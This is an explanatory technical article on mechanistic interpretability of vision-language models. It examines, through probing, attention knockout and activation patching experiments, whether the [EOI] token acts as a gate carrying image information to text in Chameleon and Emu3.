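The causal mask limits how much information some tokens can hold. Chameleon's 32nd image token can attend to only itself and the 31 image tokens before it, about 3% of the image, so it cannot hold a summary of the whole image, however much attention it receives. (If the 1,024 image tokens form a 32 by 32 grid read row by row, the 32nd is the end of the top row.) The last image token and [EOI] can attend to the whole image.

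Another quick check is whether the token's vector changes from image to image. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some image tokens receive attention although they are irrelevant to the question. These tokens, called visual sinks, have extremely large values in the same few dimensions of the residual stream where the BOS token does. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the vectors of such tokens are almost the same for every image, with a similarity above 0.95, even before the first layer of the language model, where the tokens do not yet act as sinks.

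A vector that is constant across images rules out a token only if it is measured at the layer where text tokens attend to that token. [EOI] also starts out as the same vector after every image, because it is always the same special token, and it can acquire content only in the layers that follow. A similarity of 0.95 is not conclusive either, because two vectors can share one large component and differ in small ones that may distinguish an owl from a flamingo.

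### Neighbourhood overlap

A probe tests whether some property of the input, such as the animal's species, can be recovered from a vector inside the model. Many probes are small classifiers that need training. Serra and colleagues use neighbourhood overlap, which needs none. They run n labelled images through the model and store the residual stream of one token at one layer. For each of the n vectors they find the k nearest others, with k = 30, and count how many come from an image with the same label. The overlap is the average of that fraction:

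χ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ [yᵢ = yⱼ]

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbours of vector i, y is the label, and the square brackets equal 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. A component that is the same in all vectors doesn't affect the straight-line distance between them, so this kind of probe can find information in small variations that the similarity check misses.

With 100 classes of 100 images each, a random neighbour has the same label with probability 99/9,999, so a token with no information about the class would have an overlap of about 0.01. In Chameleon-7B, [EOI] has an overlap above 0.4, so on average more than 12 of its 30 nearest neighbours show the same kind of animal. The overlap is near zero for both the 32nd image token and the last one.

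| Token in Chameleon-7B | Share of image attention | Multiple of uniform share | Image tokens it can attend to | Neighbourhood overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [EOI] | 40–50% (layers 2–6) | 410–510 | 1,024 | above 0.4 |
| 32nd image token | above 60% at its peak | over 600 | 32 | near 0 |
| Last image token | 66–86% (middle and final layers) | 680–880 | 1,024 | near 0 |

The two tokens with the highest peaks hold almost no information about the class, while [EOI], which has the lowest peak, holds a lot. The result is the same in Chameleon-34B and Emu3, where the overlap is high across the layers for [EOI] and close to zero for all the other tokens. This is easy to understand for Emu3's size tokens, because the size of a picture gives little information about the animal in it.

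An overlap of 0.4 is more impressive than it sounds, because about 60 of the 100 classes are dog breeds and a neighbour only counts if it has exactly the same label. If a beagle's vector clearly represents "dog" but its neighbour is a bloodhound, that neighbour doesn't count. The overlap can also overstate how much a token holds about the class, because class and background are correlated. Killer whales are usually photographed in water, so a token that held only the background colour would still have an overlap above chance.

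Serra and colleagues repeated the test with MS-COCO captions, which describe whole scenes. They turned each caption into a vector with a separate text encoder and compared the neighbours of an image token's vectors with the neighbours of the captions. [EOI] again matched best in the native models, so its result is not limited to animal species. In the non-native models, the information was spread over the tokens inside the image.

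A token's highest share of attention and its highest overlap could also come from different layers, so they are evidence of a channel only if the token has both in the same layer. For example, the text attends most to [EOI] in layers 2 to 6, but Ogata and Nakashima's noise experiment suggests that the image tokens are still indispensable in those layers. [EOI] may therefore get its largest share of attention before it holds enough information to answer a question about the picture, and pass on most of its information later, when its share is smaller.

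### What a low overlap can miss

A near-zero overlap with class labels shows that the vectors do not cluster by class. The token may still hold other content, such as colours, the number of objects or their positions. Blocking the last image token in Chameleon-7B lowers image caption scores even though its overlap is near zero. That token may hold something the labels do not capture, or it may supply a constant that later layers depend on.

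The measure can miss even information about the class. For example, suppose one number in each vector is 1 for flamingos and −1 for owls, while a hundred others vary at random between images with a standard deviation of 10. The random numbers almost entirely determine which vectors are close together, so about half of the neighbours have the right label, which is chance with two classes. But the first number alone always identifies the animal, and a trained linear classifier could find it, as could an attention head whose value matrix picks out that direction.

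A low overlap is therefore weak evidence for ruling out a token permanently. The evidence is stronger if a trained classifier also fails and the result is the same for several kinds of label.

### Information that a token holds but the model does not use

A high overlap shows that an outside observer with 10,000 labelled images can find the information in the vector, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Janus's [EOI] token is rich in information, yet the model answers just as well when the text cannot attend to that token.

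The difference between Janus and Chameleon probably comes from their image encoders. Janus uses SigLIP, whose output already represents what a picture shows in a form close to language. Any token that attends to a few of these vectors will pick up the subject of the picture, whether or not anything later uses it. Chameleon's image tokens describe local detail, so if the vectors at a later token cluster by species, the transformer must have computed that information. A high overlap at [EOI] is therefore stronger evidence of a gate in Chameleon than in Janus, though it is not proof in either.

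Information can go unused because the value vectors omit it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, each head computes a value vector of 128 numbers from a residual stream of 4,096, so the residual stream can vary in at least 3,968 independent directions without changing a given head's value vector, except in scale. If the species is encoded only in directions that don't affect the value vectors of the heads attending to a token, a probe of the residual stream will find it, but it will not reach the text. Probing those heads' value vectors is a stricter test because it covers only what the heads can pass on.

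The information may also reach the text but have no effect, for example because other tokens supply the same information or because later layers don't use it. Liu and colleagues compared attention with regions that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer. In several families of vision-language models, the deeper layers attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the regions that received the most attention in those layers improved the models' performance, which suggests that useful evidence had been available to them. In these cases, a token could pass both parts of the screen, receiving plenty of attention and holding the right content, and still not influence the model's output.

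## Blocking attention to the token

In Janus, [EOI] holds plenty of information about the image, but the model's answers do not depend on the token. To test whether a model depends on a token, researchers stop other tokens from attending to it and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) credits this technique, attention knockout, to Geva and colleagues and uses it to cut links in chosen layers, such as those between image and question. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking attention to the token in every head of every layer closes the direct route from it. Information can still travel indirectly through tokens outside the block.

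### The procedure

To test whether [EOI] is a gate in Chameleon, an experimenter would do the following:

1. Choose a task that the model cannot do without the information, such as captioning a photograph, and score the unmodified model on it.
2. Choose the attending tokens. For a claim about image-to-text transfer, these are all the tokens after [EOI], including the words that the model generates during the test.
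3. Choose the attended token, here [EOI].
4. Choose the layers and heads. Blocking all of them tests whether the token matters at all, and a narrower block can show where it matters.
5. Run the model on the same inputs with the block in place and compare the scores.
6. Repeat the test with other tokens blocked, as controls.

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, measured what happens when a block covers too few attending tokens. They gave vision-language models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then answer the puzzle. They blocked attention to the image in two ways at the point where the model names the fruit. "Lazy" blocking stops only the token producing the name from attending to the image. "Total" blocking stops every token after the image from attending to it, so none of them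 can pass image information along.

| Model | No block | Lazy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

The percentages are the share of fruits that each model named correctly. In both 7B models, lazy blocking reduced accuracy much less than total blocking, so a lot of information must have reached the name through intermediate tokens. The smallest model did worse under lazy blocking. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the model denying that there was a fruit or naming other things from the puzzle, such as money. A lower score therefore does not always mean that less information got through.

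A total block does not bring accuracy to zero either. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed apple or banana, and the Qwen models sometimes corrected their answers a few words later, after the block ended. Timing also matters, because a total block during the words "The fruit in the image is" did no harm in any of the four models.

Serra and colleagues avoid the lazy gap by blocking attention to the token from all text tokens after the image, in all heads. They drew 2,000 random examples from each dataset and scored every model with and without the block.

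### Three ways to block

An experimenter can remove a token's contribution at three points in the calculation. Let b be the token to block, and let rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ be a head's normal output for the attending token i.

Masking before the softmax sets the score sᵢ_b to minus infinity. The weight on b becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. The head's output becomes

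rᵢ′ = (rᵢ − Aᵢ_b v_b) / (1 − Aᵢ_b)

Zeroing after the softmax sets the weight Aᵢ_b to zero and leaves the others as they are, which gives

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − Aᵢ_b v_b

Value zeroing sets v_b to zero and keeps all the attention weights. For a given attending token, this produces the same output as zeroing its attention weight on b after the softmax.

Suppose a text token gives 0.6 of its attention to [EOI], 0.3 to the BOS marker and 0.1 to the image tokens.

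| Method | Weight on [EOI] | Weight on BOS | Weight on image tokens | Total | Contribution of [EOI] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 × its value |
| Mask before softmax | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | none |
| Zero after softmax | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | none |
| Value zeroing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | none |

Masking multiplies the image tokens' contribution by 2.5. This makes a bypass route more likely to compensate for the loss, but it also gives later layers a larger input from those tokens than they normally get. Zeroing leaves the bypass at its usual strength and reduces the norm of the head's output.

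Zeroing and masking can give opposite results for an attention sink. If a sink receives 0.9 of the attention and its value vector is close to zero, zeroing its weight changes almost nothing. Masking it multiplies the other tokens' weights by ten, so a head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a lot. Masking would therefore make the sink look vital even though it carries no information, which makes zeroing the better test of whether a sink passes anything on. For a token with a long value vector, neither method is neutral, so it is safest to run both.

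An experimenter can zero the attention weight on a token for text tokens only, but zeroing the token's value vector affects every token that attends to it. For example, zeroing the values of all image tokens would also stop [EOI] from collecting information about the picture, so the experiment could not show whether [EOI] alone can supply that information to the text tokens.

### Which method Serra and colleagues used

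Serra and colleagues write that they zero out entries of the attention matrix, which they define as attention weights. Taken literally, this means zeroing after the softmax. The wording is not conclusive, because masking a score before the softmax also makes its weight zero.

The easyroutine library, which is on the website of Francesco Ortu, one of the paper's joint first authors, points to the same method. Its *Hooks* contains a function that multiplies chosen attention weights by zero and applies no new softmax unless the user asks for one. Its *Module Wrapper* describes an adapter that makes Chameleon's attention matrix accessible. But its *Interventions* also lists versions that act before the softmax, along with value zeroing, so the library does not prove which method produced the published numbers. Zeroing after the softmax is the most likely one, and the results below are easiest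 to understand on that assumption.

A block can also fail without anyone noticing. In easyroutine, the default multiplier is zero even for the versions that act before the softmax, where it sets the token's score to 0 instead of minus infinity. Since exp(0) = 1, the token still receives attention. If all the other scores were −3, the blocked token would receive about 20 times as much attention as any other. Applying a second softmax to the attention weights also undoes a block, because it turns a weight of zero into a positive one. Checking the altered weights catches both mistakes. The blocked weight should be exactly zero, and the weights of each attending token should add up to 1 after masking and to less than 1 after zeroing.

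### Controls

A drop in the score means little until the experimenter knows how much the model suffers from other blocks.

The simplest control is to block the same number of randomly chosen tokens. A single important image token in Chameleon would pass this test almost too easily, because blocking a random one leaves 1,023 others, but the control matters for groups. In Pixtral, blocking all the end-of-line tokens, which mark the ends of rows in the image, lowered the MS-COCO captioning score from 0.68 to 0.61. These tokens may do something special, or blocking that many tokens may always lower the score by about as much. The knockout tables of Serra and colleagues don't include random tokens, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same tables, blocking only the 1,025th token in Pixtral lowered the score almost as much, to 0.62.

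Blocking attention to other highly attended tokens is a stricter control. If high attention made a token important, blocking any of them should do about as much harm as blocking the candidate.

The complementary block leaves the candidate open and stops the text from attending to all the other tokens that could supply the information. For [EOI], this means cutting the text off from every image token while [EOI] itself can still attend to them. Together with the block on the candidate, it distinguishes four cases:

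| | Blocking the other tokens does little harm | Blocking the other tokens does great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking the candidate does great harm** | The candidate looks like a gate | The model needs both |
| **Blocking the candidate does little harm** | Either route is enough | The other tokens are the main channel |

### The results for Chameleon-7B

Serra and colleagues used four measures, one each for VQAv2, MS-COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. VQAv2 is a set of questions about images. MS-COCO and Flickr30k are sets of photographs to caption, scored with CIDEr, which compares short word sequences in the model's caption with those in captions by people and gives rare sequences more weight. For ImageNet, the prompt ends with "This animal is a", and the figure is the neighbourhood overlap between the class labels and the final prompt token's vector at the model's output, not the accuracy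 of an answer.

| Text tokens cannot attend to | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no block) | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| [EOI] | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 32nd image token | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Last image token | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| All image tokens, but not [EOI] | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The 32nd image token shows that high attention is not enough to make a token a gate. It receives more than 60% of the text's attention to the image in some layers, but blocking it changed none of the four scores by more than 0.01.

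Even 60% of the image attention may be a small part of all attention. Gupta and colleagues tested a token that receives a large share of the total. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the marker at the start of the input received about 30% of all attention, averaged over every layer and head. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to it throughout the answer, the share of correctly named fruits rose from 64.9% to 71.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose first token also receives a lot of attention, the share rose from 64.8% to 67.0%.

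The improvement is probably not real. Fruit accuracy also rose, to 70.7% and 66.3%, when the researchers blocked the instruction only after the model had named the fruit, and a block cannot change a word the model has already produced. The runs with blocks may have left out examples where the model gave no usable answer. Compared with 70.7% and 66.3%, blocking the start marker changed fruit accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the conclusion that it did no harm still holds.

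Unlike blocking the 32nd token, blocking [EOI] cut the MS-COCO score by 92% and the Flickr30k score by 88%, and the ImageNet overlap dropped to 0.01, the level of chance. All 1,024 image tokens were still open to the text, but they were not an adequate substitute. When only [EOI] was open, the overlap stayed at its normal level. Chameleon-7B therefore fits the top left case in the table of controls when the information is an animal's species.

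The captioning results are less clear-cut. With only [EOI] open, the model kept 56% of its MS-COCO score and half of its Flickr30k score, so the text also gets something useful from the image tokens. Opening the image tokens as well raised the MS-COCO score from 0.27 to 0.48, but with only the image tokens open, the score was 0.04. If they were an independent second source of information about the picture, they would probably produce at least a mediocre caption by themselves.

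### The last image token

Blocking the last image token in Chameleon-7B lowered the score by 33% on MS-COCO, 41% on Flickr30k and 18% on VQAv2. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with 2,000 questions the standard error of a VQAv2 score near 0.5 is about 0.01, and the score fell by 0.09. These results, reported by Serra and colleagues, contradict their statement that blocking special tokens other than [EOI] "does not noticeably affect performance on any benchmarks".

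The last image token accounts for most of the harm from blocking all the image tokens. On MS-COCO, blocking them all lowered performance by 0.21, and blocking only the last one lowered it by 0.16. The drops were 0.17 and 0.14 on Flickr30k, and 0.11 and 0.09 on VQAv2. Once the last image token is blocked, blocking the other 1,023 as well seems to do little further harm.

The last image token might be a second channel that carries only details, which captions and questions often require. This would be consistent with the observed ImageNet overlap of 0.46. But when [EOI] was blocked and the last image token was left open, the captions still scored only 0.04.

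Another possibility is that the token supplies a constant that later layers depend on. Its large share of attention and near-zero overlap make it look like a sink. Losing a constant would hardly change the ImageNet measure, which ignores whatever all the vectors share, although this is only approximate because later layers do not respond linearly. Generated text is more vulnerable because the block affects every new word and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up over a caption.

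This second explanation fits the figures better, though it is still a guess. It explains why the overlap did not change and why the image tokens are useful only in combination with [EOI], since a constant cannot produce a caption when information about the picture is missing. The effect does not appear in the larger Chameleon, where blocking the last image token lowered no score by more than 0.02.

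Changes in wording could explain part of the drop. CIDEr gives higher scores to captions that share phrases with the human ones, so a model that started to write longer or oddly phrased captions would lose points even if it described the same things. Reading some of the captions would show whether they had become wrong, vague or just differently worded. To test whether the last image token carries information about the photograph or acts only as a constant, an experimenter could replace its vector with the one it has for another photograph. If the captions stayed the same, they would not depend on anything specific to the photograph in that vector.

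### Chameleon-34B and Emu3

The clearest evidence for a gate comes from Chameleon-34B. Blocking [EOI] reduced both caption scores to 0.01, while leaving only [EOI] open reduced them from 0.47 to 0.46 on MS-COCO and from 0.41 to 0.39 on Flickr30k. The ImageNet overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.42 with only [EOI] open, and to 0.00 or 0.04, depending on the table, with [EOI] blocked. The first image token is another case where high attention does not make a token a gate. It is one of the three tokens that receive the most attention in this model, but blocking it lowered no score by more than 0.03.

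On VQAv2, the complementary block lowered Chameleon-34B's score more, from 0.59 to 0.50. Many of these questions concern a particular object or a small part of the picture, and a single vector may not hold every detail someone could ask about. [EOI] comes before the question, so under the causal mask the question cannot affect what it stores. The text tokens can attend to the image after the question has appeared, so the question can affect what they take from it. [EOI] may therefore be a gate for the gist of a picture but only the larger of two channels for its details.

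Emu3 is a weaker case:

| Text tokens in Emu3 cannot attend to | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no block) | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| [EOI] | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| All image tokens, but not [EOI] | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

With [EOI] blocked, Emu3 kept about half of its caption scores and more than two thirds of its ImageNet overlap. On VQAv2, blocking the image tokens hurt performance more than blocking [EOI]. Serra and colleagues conclude that communication in Emu3 flows mainly through [EOI], which fits the caption results but not the VQAv2 results. If a gate is a token that information cannot adequately bypass, [EOI] qualifies only if half the normal caption score counts as inadequate.

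Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so Serra and colleagues trained the image-generating version further on questions, captions and instructions before these experiments. Such training can change the routes that information takes, and Serra and colleagues also present a fine-tuning method that removes a narrow gate by spreading the transfer over many image tokens. The extra training might therefore have increased or decreased Emu3's reliance on [EOI].

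The models also differ when only some layers are blocked. Serra and colleagues started with the final layer and extended the block backwards, evaluating MS-COCO captions at each step. In the Chameleon models, blocking attention to [EOI] in only the last few layers severely harmed the captions. In Emu3, this happened only when the block covered all layers.

The Chameleon result is a little surprising if [EOI] matters only as a source of information. The text could still attend to [EOI] in all the earlier layers, including the middle ones, where its vector contains a lot of information about the picture. Perhaps the model gets some of the information from [EOI] very late, since the text's attention to [EOI] rises again in the last two layers of the 7B model. Or the final layers may need some contribution from [EOI] regardless of what it contains, in which case part of the harm would not come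 from lost information.

### Models in which the image tokens carry the information

In the non-native models, blocking [EOI] has almost no effect, but blocking the image tokens severely degrades performance. The table compares these models with the native ones. It includes VILA-U, which Serra and colleagues count as non-native even though it can generate images.

| Model | MS-COCO: no block | [EOI] blocked | Image tokens blocked | VQAv2: no block | [EOI] blocked | Image tokens blocked |
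|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

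LLaVA-OneVision showed almost the opposite pattern to Chameleon-34B. Its Flickr30k score was 0.70 without a block, 0.71 with [EOI] blocked and 0.02 with the image tokens blocked. Its ImageNet overlap fell from 0.50 to 0.45 with [EOI] blocked and to 0.05 with the image tokens blocked.

The Chameleon results are more convincing because the same block hardly lowered the scores of four other models. If cutting text off from [EOI] damaged any vision-language model, Chameleon's low scores could be a side effect of the method. Chameleon in particular could still be sensitive to losing [EOI] for reasons unrelated to the token's content.

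Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had never seen the picture should still get a fair number right. With the block in place, Pixtral and VILA-U scored 0.37 and 0.39, but LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00. The zeros suggest that the block did more than hide the picture and left those two models unable to give a normal answer at all. Captioning and ImageNet overlap collapsed in all four models, which still supports the view that the information comes from the image tokens.

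The same guessing makes it hard to interpret the 0.25 that Chameleon-7B scored on VQAv2 with [EOI] blocked. The model may have got some information about the picture by another route, or it may have answered from the questions alone. To find out, one could run it on the same questions without any picture. If it still scores 0.25, the VQAv2 result is not evidence that information bypassed [EOI].

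## Replacing the token's content

Blocking attention to [EOI] shows that Chameleon-7B depends on that token, but not whether it uses information about the picture or only a constant. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by leaving attention to [EOI] unblocked and changing the token's content.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference between deleting and replacing a vector with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's vectors encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting a vector harms the model's output if the output depends on any of these facts. Replacing it with the vector from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. This technique is called activation patching, or in some papers causal tracing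 or interchange intervention.

### How a patch works

Suppose the donor input is a photograph of an owl and the base input is a photograph of a flamingo, both followed by "This animal is a". To patch [EOI], an experimenter would do the following:

1. Run the model on the owl. Save the residual stream at [EOI] after one layer, say layer 15, and the probabilities of the next word.
2. Run the model on the flamingo without changing anything, and save the probabilities again.
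3. Run the flamingo a second time, but overwrite the vector at [EOI] after layer 15 with the one saved from the owl. Let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Check whether the probabilities have moved from those of the flamingo towards those of the owl.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of photographs and for every layer.

In the patched run, the image tokens still come from the flamingo image, and the text tokens keep whatever information they took from [EOI] up to layer 15. From layer 16 on, the text tokens attend to an [EOI] that holds the vector saved from the owl run. If the model answers "owl", the saved vector was sufficient to produce that answer in that context, which is how *PatchLens* (2026) interprets such a shift. A constant could not have caused this change, because it would be the same in both runs.

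### Measuring whether the output follows the donor

Serra and colleagues compare the patched run's next-word probabilities q with the donor's probabilities p. For each word in the vocabulary they take the smaller of the two, and they add up the results:

Similarity(q, p) = Σᵢ min(qᵢ, pᵢ)

The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if no word has a positive probability in both. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words.

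| Word | Owl (donor) | Flamingo, no patch | Flamingo, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| flamingo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Similarity to donor | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

For the patched run, the sum is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9. Without a patch, it is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, because for both photographs the model considers "bird" fairly likely and assigns a little probability to the other animal. A similarity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the unpatched run's score.

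The researchers also count how often the donor's class becomes more probable than the base class. This count is easier to understand than the similarity score but more likely to mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model tends to lower the original answer's probability, since that answer had most of the probability before the patch. If a patch erased the animal's identity without supplying a new one, the donor's class could still win about half the time. The similarity score helps detect this. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, a damaged model would probably give much of its probability to words that had little probability in the donor run, so the score would stay low.

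### The [EOI] experiment

For their patching experiment, Serra and colleagues arranged 20 ImageNet animal classes in 10 pairs and drew 100 photographs from each class. They inserted [EOI] vectors from one class of a pair into runs on the other, one layer at a time. Chameleon-34B refused to complete "This animal is a", so they preceded the prompt with an instruction to answer with a single word, number or short phrase.

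| Model | Peak similarity to donor | Donor's class more probable than base class |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.86 | about 90% |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.86 | about 90% |
| Emu3 | 0.70 | about 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | no effect | never |

Janus and Pixtral behaved like LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon, replacing one vector was usually enough to change the animal the model named, even though all 1,024 image tokens still came from the original photograph. This is strong evidence that [EOI] passes on information about the picture, which the knockout could not show. The Emu3 result is weaker, because 75% is only halfway between an even split and a complete switch.

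The test is fairly easy because the animals are paired alphabetically, which matches the lionfish with the macaw and the green mamba with the grey whale. A vector that encoded only "something under water" would favour the lionfish over the macaw. The high similarity in Chameleon suggests that [EOI] holds more than that, but pairing two breeds of dog would better test whether it holds the exact kind of animal.

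A patch also reveals only information that differs between the two inputs. Both prompts ask for the name of an animal, so the experiment cannot show whether [EOI] carries the number of animals or their positions. To test for the number, one could use two photographs that differ mainly in how many animals they show, and ask the model to count them.

### Why the effect depends on the layer

Patching [EOI] in the first layers has almost no effect, because the donor's vector does not yet contain any information about the owl. Even if it contained a little, [EOI] would still receive information about the flamingo from the image tokens in later layers.

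The patch starts to work at about 30% of the model's depth, or around layer 10 of 32 in Chameleon-7B. By then the token already contains information from the image. Its neighbourhood overlap with the animal classes is near zero in the first five layers and above 0.4 from layer 9. Ogata and Nakashima found in their noise experiment that Chameleon's answers stopped depending on the image tokens at about the same depth. They also found that a linear classifier could recover the subject of the picture from those tokens best at layer 8 and less well afterwards.

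The effect falls quickly after about 70% of the depth (layer 22 in Chameleon-7B) and is almost gone in the last layer. By that point, the information about the flamingo has already moved from [EOI] to the text tokens, so replacing the content of [EOI] with the owl's has little effect. The decline is more gradual in Emu3, which suggests that the text tokens read from [EOI] throughout the second half of the model.

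Serra and colleagues conclude that most of the information reaches the last token in the middle layers, but judging by their curve, this seems to happen somewhat later. If a patch at layer 20 still changes the answer, the text must get the decisive information from [EOI] after layer 20, or at least enough to override what it had before. At that stage [EOI] receives only 8 to 12% of the text's attention to the image, so it passes on that information long after its share of attention has peaked.

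In the knockout experiments, blocking [EOI] in only the last few layers severely harmed Chameleon's captions. Yet replacing the token's content that late hardly changes which animal the model names. Some of the harm may therefore come from losing a contribution from [EOI] that is much the same for every picture. The comparison is imperfect, since a caption needs more than the name of an animal.

The same decline can occur during a written answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured objects and let it reason in writing. Partway through, they replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those of another image. When they did this before the model had written down the colours it needed, its answers moved towards the count in the other image. The replacement had a smaller effect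 once the colours were in the text.

### Controls for a replacement

A patch can change the answer for reasons other than the donor's content, and controls can rule out many of these. In the table, the base is a flamingo, and the donor is an owl unless otherwise noted.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Expected result if [EOI] is a gate for the animal | Reported by Serra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
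| Layer sweep | Patch [EOI] at each layer separately | "Owl" only in a middle range of layers | Yes |
| Other models | Patch [EOI] in models that do not depend on it | "Flamingo" in those models | Yes |
| Same-class donor | Insert [EOI] from another flamingo | "Flamingo" | No |
| Another token | Patch the 32nd or the last image token instead | "Flamingo" | No |
| Direction only | Replace the direction of [EOI]'s value vectors and keep their length | "Owl" | No |
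| Reverse patch | Replace every image token but leave [EOI] alone | "Flamingo" | No |

A same-class donor tests whether replacement itself damages the output. A vector from a second flamingo also differs in detail from the surrounding image tokens, but the correct answer is still "flamingo". If the model stopped answering "flamingo", the mismatch would be the cause. In Chameleon, the output after replacement is very similar to the donor's, which already makes general damage an unlikely explanation, so this control matters more for Emu3.

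Patching another token for comparison shows whether the effect is specific to the candidate token. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) made this comparison between groups of tokens. It gave nine vision-language models pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana, and inserted vectors from a picture of an ordinary yellow one. Replacing the vectors at all positions switched 60 to 84% of the answers to the usual colour. Replacing only the text tokens' vectors switched 0 to 2%, so nearly all of the effect at the layers tested came from the image tokens.

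Such comparisons can also show that information is in unexpected tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested where a model stores the left-to-right order of coloured squares. Patching only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but also patching the strips of background around them switched it immediately. Much of the information about the order was therefore in tokens that showed only background.

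Replacing only the direction of a value vector separates what the token passes on from how strongly it does so. If v is the token's value vector and u is the donor's, the new vector is

v′ = ‖v‖ × u / ‖u‖

For example, if v is (5, 0) and u is (6, 8), the donor's vector is twice as long as the original. The rescaled vector is (3, 4), which has the donor's direction and the original length of 5. An ordinary patch of the residual stream would also change the token's key, so the text might attend to [EOI] more or less. Editing only the value keeps that layer's attention weights fixed. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* used this method in a robot-control model and made the same replacement at two other tokens for comparison.

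The reverse patch tests whether the image tokens still influence the answer when [EOI] keeps its original content. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar swap of all the visual tokens at one layer, with the text tokens left unchanged. According to the paper, vectors from a real image keep their normal scale, so a changed answer reflects different visual evidence and not numerical instability. A swap also makes a weak influence easier to notice than Ogata and Nakashima's noise did, because it supplies a competing answer as well as removing the original image.

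The layer of the swap matters here too. If an experimenter swapped the image tokens at layer 3, [EOI] would pick up the owl from them in later layers, and the answer would change even if [EOI] were the only channel. A swap at layer 15 mostly avoids this problem but misses any information that moved directly from the image tokens to the text tokens in earlier layers. To cover all layers, the experimenter can give the model the owl image from the start and keep [EOI] fixed at its flamingo vectors in every layer.

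### Why a successful patch does not exclude a bypass

A patch can completely control the output even when the patched token is not a gate between image and text. In any of these models, replacing the final prompt token's vector after the last layer gives a similarity of 1, because the model computes the next word from that vector alone. The donor's vector already contains everything the token collected in the earlier layers, by any route.

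A patch also leaves the other routes open. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that when it replaces the state of a prompt's final token, that token can still attend to all the unchanged tokens before it. After a patch at [EOI], every text token can still attend to the image tokens, which encode the flamingo. An answer of "owl" shows that [EOI] outweighed the image tokens, but doesn't rule out that they also supplied information.

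Suppose the evidence adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "owl" to that of "flamingo". [EOI] contributes 5 points in favour of its animal, and the image tokens contribute 2 in favour of theirs.

| | [EOI] holds flamingo | [EOI] holds owl |
|---|---|---|
| **Image tokens show flamingo** | −7 | +3 |
| **Image tokens show owl** | −3 | +7 |

Patching [EOI] in the flamingo run moves the log-odds from −7 to +3, which makes "owl" 20 times as probable as "flamingo". If these were the only two words, the similarity to the donor would be about 0.95. If the experimenter blocked [EOI] instead, the image tokens would still keep the log-odds at −2, and the model would name the flamingo with a probability of 88%. In this example, patching [EOI] changes the answer even though the image tokens can bypass it and produce the correct answer on their own.

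The reverse patch would expose the bypass if the experimenter checked the log-odds as well as the winning word. The answer stays "flamingo", but the log-odds move from −7 to −3. They would have stayed at −7 if the image tokens had no influence. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend differences of this kind over accuracy because contributions inside a transformer tend to add up on this scale, and because accuracy misses every change that does not cross a threshold.

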